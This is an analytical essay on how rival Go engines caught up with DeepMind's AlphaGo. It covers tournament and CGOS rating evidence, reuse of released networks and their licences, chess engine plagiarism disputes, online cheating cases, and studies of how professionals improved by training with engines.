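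The same event had a better format than most because a single accidental loss did not eliminate a program. Yamashita reported that 14 programs played seven rounds, and the top six then played a round-robin.

A bigger limit is that AlphaGo never entered any of these events, so their results cannot show when another engine caught up with it. A forum member who made this point in spring 2018, in the thread *Facebook release Zero bot, open source code/weights*, thought Fine Art had probably ranked second to AlphaGo until PhoenixGo perhaps took second place.

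Each tournament's champion was the best only of the programs whose teams chose to enter. Golaxy did not compete in the computer tournament at Fuzhou, but it beat Ke Jie in the same city on the tournament's first day. Power's list for Rizhao has no American entry, so neither ELF OpenGo nor KataGo played there under its own name, although Jane Street had by then trained KataGo to match ELF OpenGo.

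Tencent hosted the 2018 summer competition on its own server and won it with its own engine, Fine Art. This is a reason for caution, but Fine Art had already won two tournaments in Tokyo, hosted by a university and a television channel, and it had also lost to Golaxy on Fox, Tencent's server. Golaxy's title in August 2018 is harder to assess. Power doesn't name the other contestants, so it is unclear whether Golaxy finished ahead of the program that had beaten it 7–0 a month before.

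### What KGS and CGOS add

Between these big events, programs also played each other in regular online tournaments on the KGS Go server. The site computer-go.info lists all of them, 12 in 2016 and six in 2017. Some used smaller boards. Zen won 13 of the 18, and Aya, by the Japanese programmer Hiroshi Yamashita, won the other five.

The monthly tournament results don't reflect the changes in computer Go during those two years. Fine Art and CGI do not appear among the winners, and the fields were tiny. The monthly tournaments of 2010 had drawn between 10 and 16 programs, but after February 2016 none had more than six, and two had only two. The fields had already shrunk to between four and eight programs by 2014, so AlphaGo did not cause the decline. Meanwhile, the annual UEC Cup grew from 22 entrants in 2015 to 32 in 2016, its largest field up to then. A regular tournament series is valuable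 only as long as the strongest programs keep entering, and the new Chinese teams could play on the Fox server instead.

On CGOS, by contrast, programs can stay connected for months and play thousands of games, from which the server calculates Elo ratings. PhoenixGo played there under the name "cronus". Playing so many games largely solves the problem of small samples among engines that play each other often, but not over several years, as a discussion started by Yamashita (2021), *CGOS source on github*, showed.

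In January 2021, Rémi Coulom reconnected Crazy Stone to CGOS with the same network and hardware as a version that had played there in 2018. The 2018 copy was rated 4,065 and the 2021 copy 3,618. Taken literally, the difference of about 450 points means that the 2018 copy would win 93% of its games against a nearly identical program.

Coulom's explanation was that the old Monte Carlo programs had left the server. They had beaten GNU Go, a much weaker program from before tree search, and had lost easily to the neural-network engines, so they linked the bottom of the rating scale to the top. Without them, a strong newcomer had to earn its rating directly from games against GNU Go and ended up with a lower one. Yamashita, who maintained the server, divided its history into eras dominated by Zen, Leela Zero and KataGo, with few games between Zen and Leela Zero. Merging the two Crazy Stone versions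 into one player hardly changed the other old ratings, and Coulom concluded that the Elo model was too wrong for this data.

One reason is that engines differ in more than strength. Brian Lee illustrated this with an imaginary rock-paper-scissors server on which one program always plays rock, one always plays paper and two always play scissors. Rock gets the best rating, with two wins and one loss, only because it has two scissors programs to beat. Adding a second paper program would erase its lead.

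Go engines have weaknesses of this kind. One version of Crazy Stone, examining just 15 positions per move on a small computer's processor, twice beat a late Leela Zero network that was apparently examining 400. Both wins came from similar ladders in the opening. David Wu, KataGo's author, described another trap, a complicated corner sequence known as Mi Yuting's flying dagger. He estimated that for some pairs of engines, as many as 30% of games might go into this sequence, and one engine would make the same mistake every time and start the game behind.

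The tournament arithmetic treats every game as independent. If two engines tend to repeat an opening that one of them misplays, seven games contain less information than seven independent games would, and a 7–0 score may partly reflect that one weakness. The CGOS ratings are also limited as evidence of superhuman play, because operators often ran their engines there with only 200 or 800 positions per move. Wu thought that at those settings the engines were still at least as good as top professionals at almost everything except ladders, which could lose them a game outright.

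Wu suggested starting each game from a position about 20 moves into a human professional game and having each pair of engines play it twice, once with each color. Computer chess already used a similar method. Yamashita liked the idea and said he would think about setting up another CGOS to try it.

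## How much of the spread came from reusing released networks?

Tournament lists don't show how the engines were related. Golaxy's closest rival in Tokyo in December 2018 ran Leela Zero's network, and TSGo, fourth at Fuzhou, was derived from AQ. The strength of such an engine doesn't show that its makers could have trained one themselves. To count the groups that independently caught up with DeepMind, we need to know what each engine took from others.

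### What one engine can take from another

The simplest form of reuse is running released weights unchanged. Everyone who downloaded Leela Zero to study their games did this, as did Facebook when it used Leela Zero's public network as a test opponent.

TSGo may be an example of reuse in competition, but accounts of its origin differ. In the thread that Vargo started, a member called Hane wrote "TSGo = AQ", which suggests the same program under a new name, while Uberdude called it "based on AQ", which leaves room for further work. TSGo lost to PhoenixGo, the eventual champion, by only half a point in the first round. Two months later, Yamashita listed AQ as one of three Japanese entrants in Tencent's competition, so much the same engine had apparently played for China in April and for Japan in June.

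Developers can also put released weights into a different search. Kensuke Matsuzaki did this with Rn, the hybrid that came second in Tokyo. Rn's rollouts could correct for the komi because each one played the game to the end and counted the points. Rn finished first in the preliminaries, ahead of Golaxy, according to the organiser's *Result* page. Another entrant, the developer of Ray, considered importing a network from Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo or Minigo, but doubted he would have time.

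Go developers who continued training someone else's network are harder to find. The clearest case is within KataGo, whose volunteers began training in 2020 from the best network of Jane Street's run. Outside KataGo, the evidence is thinner. In the forum thread *AQGoPro*, a member called And listed the networks in Ah Q Go, a family of phone apps. The weaker levels used "modified" early Leela Zero networks, from number 32 for 16–18 kyu up to number 62 for 1–2 dan. The member didn't say how they were modified, so it's unclear whether they were trained further.

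The fourth option is to train a new network on released games, which avoids the most expensive step, generating them. Facebook (2019) said it published its 20 million games partly because most researchers could not afford to repeat the run.

### Why Natsukaze stayed weak

Hiroshi Yamashita tried this approach with Natsukaze, his entry in the same Tokyo tournament. According to his entry statement, he took about 720,000 Leela Zero games from September and October 2018. He removed the moves where Leela Zero tried to escape from a hopeless ladder (in about 4% of the games) or chased stones it could not catch (in 0.3%).

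He also planned to train the network on more information than Leela Zero used. It had 26 input planes (grids of numbers describing the position) instead of 17, including a marker for moves that would put stones in a ladder. It was to predict territory and the chance of winning under 41 values of komi. To find out who owned which points at the end of a game, Yamashita had the policy network of Facebook's ELF play on until it had captured all the dead stones, so Natsukaze drew on two other projects.

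Yamashita was disappointed with the result, reporting that the policy network played at only about 2,100 on the CGOS scale. He suspected the cause was a change in how Leela Zero chose its moves in self-play. It had previously picked moves at random, in proportion to the search's visits, only for the first 30 moves of a game, but now it did so throughout. If the search gave 5% of its visits to a bad move in each of 100 positions, the program would play about five moves that its own search had rated inferior.

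Yamashita thought this made the self-play games weaker by 1,000 Elo points or more. A player 1,000 points weaker would score about 0.3% against the stronger one. A network that learns to copy those moves also copies the mistakes. Matsuzaki asked what would happen if Natsukaze used Leela Zero's raw training data instead, which records how the search divided its visits among the moves, while the game record has only the move drawn.

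Yamashita's explanation was a guess, and he had changed several other things at once. But it suggests that a strong engine's games are less valuable than the engine itself. Natsukaze still came fourth in the final.

Leela Zero reused games more successfully. After Facebook released its network in May 2018, volunteers generated games with it as well as with their own, and the project added those games to its training data. Leela Zero's later networks therefore benefited from Facebook's 2,000 GPUs.

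Code can also spread without weights. CuriosAI built SAI by changing Leela Zero's code, but trained its 9 by 9 networks from random play on two PCs with entry-level graphics cards. The developer of *Sayuri* first borrowed Leela Zero's board code, search and network format, and later followed KataGo's research instead. In 2020, Matsuzaki released a 9 by 9 engine that combined Leela Zero's code with learning methods like KataGo's (Yamashita 2020, *rn-6.3.0 released*, Computer-go list).

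### What the licences allowed

Nearly all of this reuse was legal, because the developers had given permission in advance. The licences of KataGo and ELF OpenGo let companies use the code in closed products as long as they keep the copyright notice. Facebook released its records of games against professionals under similar terms, as PyTorch's *Releases* page shows. Yamaguchi lists AQ under the MIT licence, so if he had already chosen it by April 2018, TSGo's makers needed no further permission.

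Leela Zero's GPL also allows commercial use, but it requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share the source code. Running a modified version on one's own computer isn't distribution, so the GPL didn't require tournament entrants to reveal anything, or companies whose customers only sent positions to their servers.

Apps are different because users receive a copy. Elsewhere in the *AQGoPro* thread, the member who announced that the app had added the SAI engine said it needed an activation code. The GPL lets sellers charge for a program but not withhold its source code from customers. The thread doesn't establish whether the app's makers withheld it.

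None of the licences above bars commercial use, which would have let hobbyists use an engine while stopping companies from selling it. In many countries it is also unclear whether copyright protects learned network weights, so a licence may bind people who copy the code more firmly than people who copy only the weights. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *PhoenixGo*, asked users to consider mentioning the program in their own documentation but did not legally require it.

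### How a tournament judged originality

A tournament's rules can forbid reuse that a program's licence allows. In 2017, the AI Ryusei tournament in Tokyo admitted programs to its final only if they chose their moves with "original modules". Its *Requirements* defined these as code that the entrants had written themselves, which excluded code copied from public programs and "a result from machine learning done by others". Programs built on other people's code could play in the preliminaries if their makers had permission and had added something of their own.

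The organisers dropped this division a year later. AI Ryusei's *Requirements* (2018) let any entrant use other people's code with permission, but the entrant had to declare it and add an "explicit unique contrivance". AI Ryusei's *Important changes* (2018) also required every entrant to submit a description of the program for publication. The 2017 rules would have kept Matsuzaki's hybrid, which nearly won in 2018, out of the final, because Leela Zero's weights came from someone else's machine learning. Natsukaze is harder to classify under the 2017 rules, because Yamashita trained the network himself, but on another program's games.

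AI Ryusei's *Regulations* (2018) still included a Creative Award for innovative programs. The award went to BSK, which finished ninth. Its developer had trained it on 5,000 of his own games.

Developers who did more of the work themselves generally finished lower. In *AI 竜星戦 2018 参加プログラム「nlp」アピール文*, Wakai (2018) explained that he had written the code that chose nlp's moves, following AlphaGo's 2016 design, and had trained it on human games. It came seventh. Maru, which had its own network for predicting territory, came eighth. According to *囲碁プログラム「Maru」*, its developer was also training a version without human games, on hardware an individual could own. Rn and Natsukaze, which both used Leela Zero's work, came second and fourth. This is one tournament with few entrants, but it suggests that hobbyists did better by reusing others' work than by doing more of it themselves.

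### Chess had the same arguments in court and out of it

Computer chess had more bitter disputes, partly because people could make money selling engines. The most famous concerned Vasik Rajlich's program Rybka, which won the World Computer Chess Championship every year from 2007 to 2010. In June 2011 the International Computer Games Association (ICGA), which ran the championship, stripped Rybka of its titles and banned Rajlich for life. It concluded that he had plagiarised two earlier programs, Crafty and Fruit, and had broken the rule that entrants must either write their own game-playing code or name its authors.

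The case about Fruit mostly concerned Rybka's evaluation function, which scores positions. The ICGA's investigators found that it used nearly the same features as Fruit's, with much more overlap than among other engines. They also found that Fruit's formulas, with different constants, reproduced Rybka's tables of values for pieces on particular squares. They argued that nobody would make so many of the same choices independently.

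Rajlich denied that Rybka contained other people's game-playing code, though he had said openly that he studied Fruit's source code closely and took many ideas from it. His defender Søren Riis argued that Rybka represented the board differently, so its code could not be a copy, and that programmers had always borrowed ideas. In 2015 the ethics commission of FIDE, the international chess federation, warned the ICGA because the ICGA's rules provided no basis for a lifelong ban, but it did not clear Rajlich of plagiarism.

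Under the stricter reading of originality, much of computer Go would not count as original. Leela Zero copied AlphaGo Zero's network design almost exactly. Go players did not call it a clone, because DeepMind had published the design and Leela Zero's author, Gian-Carlo Pascutto, said openly where it came from. This openness avoided much of the dispute over Rybka, a chess program accused of copying other programs without credit.

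Similar questions arose about Robert Houdart's Houdini. Critics said that its first version, from 2010, was largely RobboLito, an open engine. Rajlich maintained that RobboLito's family of programs came from reverse engineering Rybka. Houdart acknowledged taking ideas from open engines, including Stockfish, but presented Houdini as his own program. The dispute over the early versions was never settled. Leaked source code later convinced Stockfish's developers that Houdini 6, from 2017, was derived from their engine.

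ChessBase, a German company that sold Houdini, was also at the centre of the Fat Fritz disputes. The first Fat Fritz, from 2019, ran a new network by Albert Silver in the search of Leela Chess Zero, the open engine that grew out of Leela Zero. Fat Fritz 2, from February 2021, put another of Silver's networks into Stockfish. Both combined a borrowed search with a new network, the reverse of Matsuzaki's hybrid.

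ChessBase argued that Silver's larger network was new work and, correctly, that the GPL allows people to sell modified programs. Stockfish's developers replied that Fat Fritz 2 was their engine with minor changes, that the advertising misled customers who paid about 100 euros for it, and that ChessBase had not properly given buyers the source code or told them about their rights. They terminated ChessBase's licence and, when the company continued to distribute Stockfish, sued in Munich in July 2021.

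The parties settled in November 2022. ChessBase agreed not to sell programs containing Stockfish for a year, after which it could do so again under the GPL. It also agreed to appoint someone to oversee compliance with free-software licences. Because they settled, no court ruled on how much a new network changes an old engine.

### How to detect a copy

To check whether one engine copies another, chess programmers often start by giving both the same few thousand positions, with the same short thinking time, and counting how often they choose the same move. With 8,000 positions and agreement around 50%, the sampling error is only about one percentage point either way. Deciding what rate is suspicious is harder. Strong engines agree because many positions have one best move, and engines that learned from similar games agree even more. AlphaGo's first policy network chose the human's move 57%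 of the time without copying any program. A high rate is a good reason to look further, but a weak basis for concluding that an engine was copied. A copier can also lower the rate by changing the search.

Shared mistakes do not prove that one program reused another's network. *Spatial Average Pooling for Computer Go* reports that ELF OpenGo misplayed ladders in the same way as Leela Zero and other engines trained by AlphaGo Zero's method. Facebook trained ELF OpenGo separately from the volunteers who trained Leela Zero, so the weakness probably came from the method rather than from copying.

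Comparing the networks directly is much more reliable when the files are available. The Leela Zero project named its networks by a hash, a short code calculated from the file, and could identify the strongest network in the Ah Q Go apps as 0c4ade79. Two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical, but files with different hashes may still come from the same network, because changing a single weight changes the whole code.

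Investigators can then compare the weights one by one. Further training usually leaves a network's weights close to the original's, whereas two networks trained from different random starts have no matching pattern. Someone who copied a network could reorder its channels without changing how it plays, but investigators can search for the order that matches best. This test would miss Natsukaze, a new network trained on another engine's games.

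Code inspection can give the clearest proof of literal copying, especially when both programs' source code is available. Otherwise, investigators must reconstruct the program from the version customers run, as the ICGA's panel did with Rybka. Inspection works less well when someone has rewritten another programmer's ideas in new code, and the dispute then becomes about how much borrowing is acceptable. Inspection can also come too late. For example, Sayuri's current code may contain little of what its developer first took from Leela Zero, so the developer did well to disclose the borrowing.

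Outsiders could not use any of these methods on Fine Art, Golaxy or Handol, because their makers released neither code nor weights. They could compare moves from published games, but there were few of these and the hardware was often unknown. For the Go engines, the best evidence of reuse is usually the developers' own statements.

### How many engines were independent?

For private engines, dates are better evidence than any of these tests. Until Facebook released ELF OpenGo on 2 May 2018, nobody could download a clearly superhuman network. Leela Zero's best network from late April lost nearly all its games against Facebook's. An engine that was already far above professionals by then almost certainly did not get its strength from public weights.

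Fine Art was beating Ke Jie in early 2017, before Leela Zero existed, so it didn't reach that strength by reusing Leela Zero's networks. PhoenixGo beat Leela Zero at Fuzhou in April 2018. Golaxy had beaten Ke Jie by then, and its predecessor Abacus had been playing since 2017. Golaxy's developers could still have used Leela Zero's games in training. Beijing Thinker Technology doesn't mention this in its account of the program, but a company has little reason to advertise it.

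The table covers the seven engines outside DeepMind with the best claims to superhuman play by mid-2019. All of them benefited from DeepMind's publications to some degree, so an engine counts as independent here if it became superhuman without relying on another group's code, weights or training games.

| Engine | Group | What it took from other groups | Independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine Art | Tencent | Nothing known | Yes |
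| PhoenixGo | Tencent | Nothing known | Yes, but the same company as Fine Art |
| Golaxy | Beijing Thinker Technology | Abacus, a university program it took over | Probably |
| ELF OpenGo | Facebook | Nothing known | Yes |
| Leela Zero | Volunteers | Games by Facebook's network from May 2018 | Up to professional strength |
| KataGo | David Wu and Jane Street | Training details that Minigo had worked out | Yes |
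| Handol | NHN | Not known | Unclear |

Seven engines came from six groups, four of which were probably independent. Leela Zero is hard to classify because it reached professional strength before it could use Facebook's work, but the better evidence that it was superhuman came afterwards. NHN's Handol beat leading professionals from December 2018. Facebook's network was available to download by then, and no public evidence shows whether NHN used it.

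Adding other programs to the list would inflate the count. TSGo and AQ should count once at most. So should AQ and AQZ, the runner-up at the 2019 UEC Cup, because AQ's developer, Yu Yamaguchi, made AQZ with the companies GLOBIS and Tripleize. SAI, Rn and Natsukaze show that a small team could do interesting work with Leela Zero's code, weights or games, but not that another group could have reached superhuman strength without them.

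Reuse therefore had little effect on how soon the first groups caught up, since Tencent, Beijing Thinker and Facebook all did so before or with Facebook's release. It had more effect on how many groups followed. From May 2018, a team with a strong tournament result might have trained its own engine, or downloaded one and found a good way to use it.

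## When could ordinary players use a superhuman engine, and did they?

Hobbyists could download the same networks as tournament teams, but many had one graphics card or none, while teams could use several. Superhuman networks were therefore public before most people could run them at full strength. To learn much from an engine, players also needed software that displayed its analysis.

### What a home computer could run

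| Date | Free engine | Hardware or search | Evidence of strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | Leela 0.9.0 | Ordinary PC | Strong amateur |
| March 2018 | AQ | One GTX 970, in a $1,200 computer | Beat professional Hajin Lee in one game |
| March 2018 | Leela Zero | Four GTX 1080s, 10 seconds a move | Beat Lee in one game |
| May 2018 | ELF OpenGo | One V100, 50 seconds a move | 20–0 against top professionals |
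| January 2021 | Networks then playing on CGOS | 200 or 800 positions a move | Level with top professionals or better, except in ladders, in David Wu's judgement |

Leela worried people as soon as its first version with a value network came out. Two weeks later, on 3 March 2017, the Korean Go site Cyberoro ran a column with a headline about the "tragic end" of online games. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) wrongly describes this Leela as "far superior to the best professional player". Leela came eighth of 12 programs at Ordos that August, and DeepZenGo, running on much better hardware than a home PC, had lost to two professionals in March. The final version, Leela 0.11, was about as strong as leading European players, according to *how go players disempower themselves to ai* (2026), an essay by Ashe Vazquez Nuñez, a competitive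 player and Go teacher.

By March 2018, a patient owner of a gaming PC could have played against a program of professional strength. Leela Zero would have needed 40 seconds a move on a single GTX 1080 to match its play against Lee, and about 100 seconds on a mid-range card.

Facebook's network made superhuman play available in May, but few players owned a V100 GPU. A home card a quarter as fast would have needed 200 seconds a move to search as deeply as Facebook's engine did against the professionals. That is too slow for most online games, but a player could leave the computer to analyse a 200-move game overnight, which would take about 11 hours.

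By 2021 the hardware hardly mattered. An engine that examines 800 positions per move in 30 seconds evaluates only about 27 positions a second, and current consumer cards are far faster than an engine needs for an even game. *Beyond AlphaGo, Can AI Earn Trust Even in Human Context?* (Code Name: BlueSpot Operations, 2026) announced a test in Seoul in which an engine on one RTX 4090 would play professionals ranked roughly 313th to 446th in the world. The organisers offered 64 million won for beating it in an even game and 1 million for beating it with six handicap stones. The prizes are evidence of the organisers' expectations but not of the results.

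### Seeing what the engine was thinking

It is hard to learn from a strong opponent that only makes moves. AlphaGo's games, including the 50 against itself that DeepMind published in May 2017, showed players only the moves. DeepMind later released a teaching tool for openings. Programs such as Lizzie, a graphical front end for open engines, showed much more than the moves. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) describes how Lizzie marks promising moves with coloured circles, prints the chance of winning on each, and shows how the engine expects the game to continue. A player can try a different move and see at once how much it loses and how the engine would punish it.

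By mid-2018 hobbyists were reviewing games this way. One member of the Life in 19x19 forum graphed the winning chances in several games at 500 playouts a move, using Leela Zero's network number 145, which was slightly newer than the one Wu had estimated to be about professional strength. An average professional game lasts 216 moves in the Korean data that Shin, Kim and Kim collected. Reviewing a game of that length at this setting takes 108,000 playouts, or one hour at 30 playouts a second.

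Players without a graphics card could use Leela Zero's networks on their phones through the Ah Q Go apps, and by May 2019 Golaxy had its own coaching app. Vazquez Nuñez remembers a paid feature on Fox, Tencent's server, that showed an engine's evaluation during live games, but can no longer find it and wonders whether the memory is mistaken.

The Chinese national team officially adopted Fine Art on 23 April 2018, only nine days before Facebook's release let anyone with a suitable computer train with a superhuman program. The team's members may have used Fine Art earlier.

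### The Metta case

The first prominent cheating dispute in Europe began before any free engine was superhuman. Around the end of 2017, Carlo Metta of Italy played Reem Ben David of Israel in the top division of the Pandanet Go European Team Championship, an online league for national teams. The Israeli team protested that Metta had used outside help.

The league manager found that 98% of Metta's moves between moves 50 and 150 were among Leela's top three choices. Metta had been a 3 dan amateur for about six years and had reached 4 dan at best, but his league results suggested 6 dan. His accusers also noted that his moves in face-to-face games resembled Leela's less. In early 2018 the organisers voided his results and banned him from the event.

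The forum thread about the ruling, *Decision* (2018), had 222 posts by the end of May. One member used Leela 0.11 to analyse another of Metta's games, against the 6 dan Andrey Kulkov. Metta chose one of Leela's top three moves 43 times out of 50 (86%), and Kulkov did so 40 times (80%). Metta played Leela's top move 31 times and Kulkov 34 times. Strong players evidently choose an engine's preferred moves most of the time without its help.

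Metta made 50 moves in the disputed part of the game against Ben David, so a 98% match with Leela means 49 moves. If his normal rate was 86%, he would match at least 49 out of 50 about once in 200 games. However, a *Decision* contributor pointed out that people had picked the game for investigation because it looked like Leela's play. Among 200 such performances in a league, about one would look this suspicious by chance. False alarms are probably more common than that, because some games contain many forced moves that any strong player would find.

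Italy appealed, and the result was known by 29 May 2018. In Pandanet's *Decision on the Italian Appeal*, the appeals commission accepted that the league manager had acted in good faith but found that the appeal had exposed weaknesses in the analysis. It concluded that nobody had proved beyond reasonable doubt that Metta broke any rules, and reversed the ruling. It also advised the European Go Federation to tighten its rules for online tournaments, for example by having players film themselves and submit the recording.

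Vazquez Nuñez nevertheless believes that Metta used engines regularly, citing Metta's later record in the championship: 9–0 in the 2018/19 season, 9–1 in the next, and 25 wins in 26 games after that. Italy had dropped to a lower division, but Vazquez Nuñez says that the opponents in the 9–0 season were about as strong as Metta was face to face, and that Metta's face-to-face level did not rise. Metta's one loss in the 26 games came under camera control. This is one player's interpretation, not an official finding, and a single game on camera is very little evidence.

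### Cheating without prizes, and for them

Cheating also spread to games without ratings or prizes. Vazquez Nuñez began teaching in 2020 at an online Go school that ran a practice league with neither, and estimates that about half the students used an engine in at least one game and one in ten did so habitually. These estimates are based on game records, confessions and interviews, and students at one school may not be typical.

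The students' explanations suggest that engines had become common. Many already had one running on a second screen and looked at it when they got stuck. Others used one to avoid seeming weak to their classmates. Some told Vazquez Nuñez that they were still making their own decisions and using the engine as a tool.

The best-documented case of a professional cheating with an engine dates from September 2020, in a tournament with $175,000 in prize money that the pandemic had moved online. A 13-year-old professional used an engine against a leading player in the round of 32. Spectators grew suspicious because she had played so well, and she confessed in November.

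Shin, Kim and Kim used the case to test their measure, the Human-AI Gap. For each move, an engine estimates how much lower the player's chance of winning is than if she had played the engine's preferred move. In the game in which she cheated, the player's gap averaged 1.02 percentage points a move over her first 50 moves, compared with 2.35 in her other games.

The difference is statistically significant, but it could not have proved that she cheated. Her usual moves varied so much (a standard deviation of 4.30 points) that the average over 50 moves would vary by about 0.6 points by chance. Her average in the cheating game was below her normal average by about 2.2 times that amount. Roughly one or two honest games in a hundred should fall that far below, so one such game among the 52 in her career would not be surprising.

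Choi and colleagues note that professionals may not consult engines or any other tool during a match. This rule is easier to enforce when everyone is in one room. For the Seoul test in April 2026, the Korea Baduk Association was to send a referee to inspect the players for cheating, and the players were to use a device provided by the organisers. Vazquez Nuñez thinks that cameras stopped nearly all cheating in the most important online tournaments during the pandemic, although a determined cheat could have got around them.

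### Did professionals play better?

Professional games are a good test of learning because engines are banned during matches. If players make better moves than before, they must have learned them beforehand. A modern engine can also evaluate old and new games by the same standard.

Shin, Kim and Kim used Leela Zero to judge 1.3 million moves played by 357 South Korean professionals between January 2014 and March 2020. The players' moves barely improved in the 19 months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, but improved clearly after Leela Zero's code came out in October 2017. Nearly all the gain was in the first 50 moves of a game, and none was visible between moves 51 and 140.

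South Korea's compulsory military service provided a comparison group. Men must serve 18 to 24 months, and soldiers had little time to study and no powerful computer. Players who were in the army when the engines appeared did not improve. After October 2017, the other players gained 0.278 percentage points a move relative to the soldiers, with a standard error of 0.094. Military service alone probably does not explain the gap, because players who served in 2015, before AlphaGo, did not fall behind in the same way.

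This comparison is weaker evidence on the effect of AlphaGo alone. Between March 2016 and October 2017, the estimated gain was 0.076 points with a standard error of 0.133, which is compatible with anything from a loss of 0.18 to a gain of about 0.34, a range that includes the later gain of 0.278. The soldiers' results therefore don't show that professionals learned nothing from AlphaGo's games, though the flat trend in the whole group suggests they learned little.

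Choi and colleagues examined 749,190 moves from 24,973 games played from 2015 to 2019, or 30 moves a game. Before Leela's release in February 2017, professionals lost an average of 2.47 points a move. Afterwards they lost 0.756 fewer points a move, a drop of about 30%. Much of the improvement came from fewer errors of 10 points or more and from smaller worst mistakes.

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) has the longest record, covering 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021. KataGo simulated 10,000 continuations for each decision. The quality of professional moves changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016–17.

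Shin and colleagues also identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence never seen before in their records. These novel moves came earlier in the game after engines arrived. Before engines, novel moves were 0.61 points worse than other moves, all else equal. Afterward, novel moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, which narrowed the gap to about 0.10 points. The researchers conclude that engines may have helped players by encouraging them to explore.

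### Learning or memorising?

Shin and colleagues tested whether professionals had improved by memorising the engine's openings. About 60% of human moves differed from the engine's choice, and those moves improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, though by then 99% of games had reached a sequence new to the records. So did moves made just after an opponent had departed from the engine's preferred line.

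Vazquez Nuñez objected to these tests in an earlier post, *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, because Go players memorise sequences in one corner at a time. The corners hardly affect each other early on, so a whole-board position can be new while every part of it is familiar. In one of Vazquez Nuñez's practice games, the position was new by move 7 compared with a database of 80,000 games, but both players were still following memorised patterns at move 36. A test that looks for new whole-board positions would miss this memorisation.

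The objection is convincing for the opening. Vazquez Nuñez goes further and argues that players have not improved in the part of the game that usually decides it, since the gains end by about move 60. That is less certain, partly because, as the author notes, a point affects the estimated chance of winning more in a close game. On an empty board, changing the komi by one point moves White's estimated chance from 60% to 44% on the author's computer, but a point matters very little once one side is far ahead. If players now reach the middle game in closer positions, the same mistakes there reduce their winning chances more than before, so players could have improved somewhat even if their average loss is unchanged. Measuring losses in points, which KataGo also estimates, would be a better test.

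These studies mostly leave out the endgame. Two cover only early moves, and Shin, Kim and Kim warn that their engine's rules made its judgements inaccurate near the end of the game. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, thinks that AI has enormously improved both openings and endgames, but that the middle game still decides the result.

### Who gained most?

Choi and colleagues found that professionals of all levels improved, and that weaker and younger players improved most. Weaker players had more mistakes to remove, and younger players may have been more willing to trust the engines or better at using them.

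The strongest players, however, changed their openings most. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied the first eight moves in each corner in professional games from 2003 to 2021. The pattern that became most common after Leela's release had hardly ever appeared before, and its share soon reached 18.7%. By 2021, the ten most common patterns made up 66.8% of those played by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% of those played by the bottom tenth.

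The findings are compatible because copying an opening is different from making fewer mistakes. Choi and colleagues suggest that engines show which move is better without explaining why, so only strong players can understand the new patterns well enough to use them. Strong players may also have had to adopt the patterns sooner because their opponents would punish weaker moves.

Openings also became much less varied. The four most common patterns rose from 8–13% of all those played to as much as 37%. A standard index of concentration rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, which is like going from 200 equally popular patterns to 20. This is a loss only if the abandoned patterns were worth keeping, and the engines rated many of them as worse.

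### Why the starting date matters

These studies start the engine era at different times. Shin and colleagues treat 2016–17 as a transition period, Choi and colleagues start with Leela in February 2017, and Shin, Kim and Kim separate AlphaGo's match in March 2016 from Leela Zero's release in October 2017. A simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the chosen event from the effects of later ones, so the improvement that Choi and colleagues date from Leela's release includes whatever players learned from the far stronger engines of 2018 and 2019.

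October 2017 is also too early for a useful open engine. Leela Zero had no trained network until November and didn't reach professional level until about March 2018. If access to strong engines caused the improvement, most of it should have come after that. Shin, Kim and Kim describe the improvement as gradual, which fits this, but their method doesn't test for a change in spring 2018.

The date when professionals improved indicates whether they learned mainly from AlphaGo's published games or needed engines they could consult at home. The games could have helped within months of March 2016, but the engines took about two years to arrive. For the quality of moves, the Korean data favor the engines, though players probably began copying new ideas earlier. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann and colleagues, 2022) reports that human moves began to match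 those of an engine like AlphaGo Zero much more often from 2017, when such an engine became public. But that happened only in the last weeks of the year, so any earlier rise must have had another source, most likely AlphaGo's own games.

### How professionals train now

KataGo is now the program players usually train with. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Shin Jin-seo targets two wins in landmark Go showdown against KataGo* reports that professionals and national team members study with it and television commentators use it on air. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, a study of games up to 2024, calls superhuman programs "ubiquitous in serious study".

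Shin Jin-seo prepared for a three-game match against KataGo in July 2026 by training against an engine of similar strength. He told reporters that he lost every practice game at first and then began to win more, but International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports him saying he had never beaten such an engine in practice. He received two handicap stones in each game of the match, losing the first on 17 July and winning the other two on 19 and 21 July.

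Park Jung-sang, a 9 dan professional who commentated on the match, credited the result to ten years of constant training with AI. Without that training, he thought, even three stones would have been difficult for a human (The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026)). The result only weakly supports this, because a player with a one-in-four chance of winning each game would win at least two of three about one time in six. Shin said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones, and before the match he had called an even game impossible to win.

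Shin used a memorised opening in his second game because he expected to lose if the game became a fight. He chose a long, complicated corner sequence that professionals call the "AlphaGo joseki". It settled about a quarter of the board within 53 moves and left KataGo fewer chances to complicate the game.

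## How long was the lag behind DeepMind?

Within a year of AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol, Tencent had a program that could beat the best professionals. Professionals got engines they could consult at home about two years after the match. The length of the lag therefore depends on whether it is measured to Tencent's program or to home use.

A group's lag at a given level of play is the time between DeepMind first showing that its engine had passed that level and the group showing the same for its own engine. An engine may be good enough for months before anyone tests it, so each date is the latest the engine could have passed the level. The measured lag can therefore be longer or shorter than the true one.

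### Level, group and clock

The table below adds professional level, which is lower than match level, near-unbeaten level and Zero level. A program reaches it by winning even games against professionals. AlphaGo did so against Fan Hui in October 2015.

The lag can be measured from the day DeepMind reached a level or the day it announced it. Fine Art first beat a professional on 23 August 2016, 319 days after Fan Hui's last game against AlphaGo but only 209 days after the news of it. The two dates are the same for the Lee Sedol match, because the games were live, but differ by about half a year for AlphaGo Zero. The announcement is the better starting point for measuring how fast other groups caught up, because they could react only to what was public. The earlier date is better for judging how far ahead DeepMind was.

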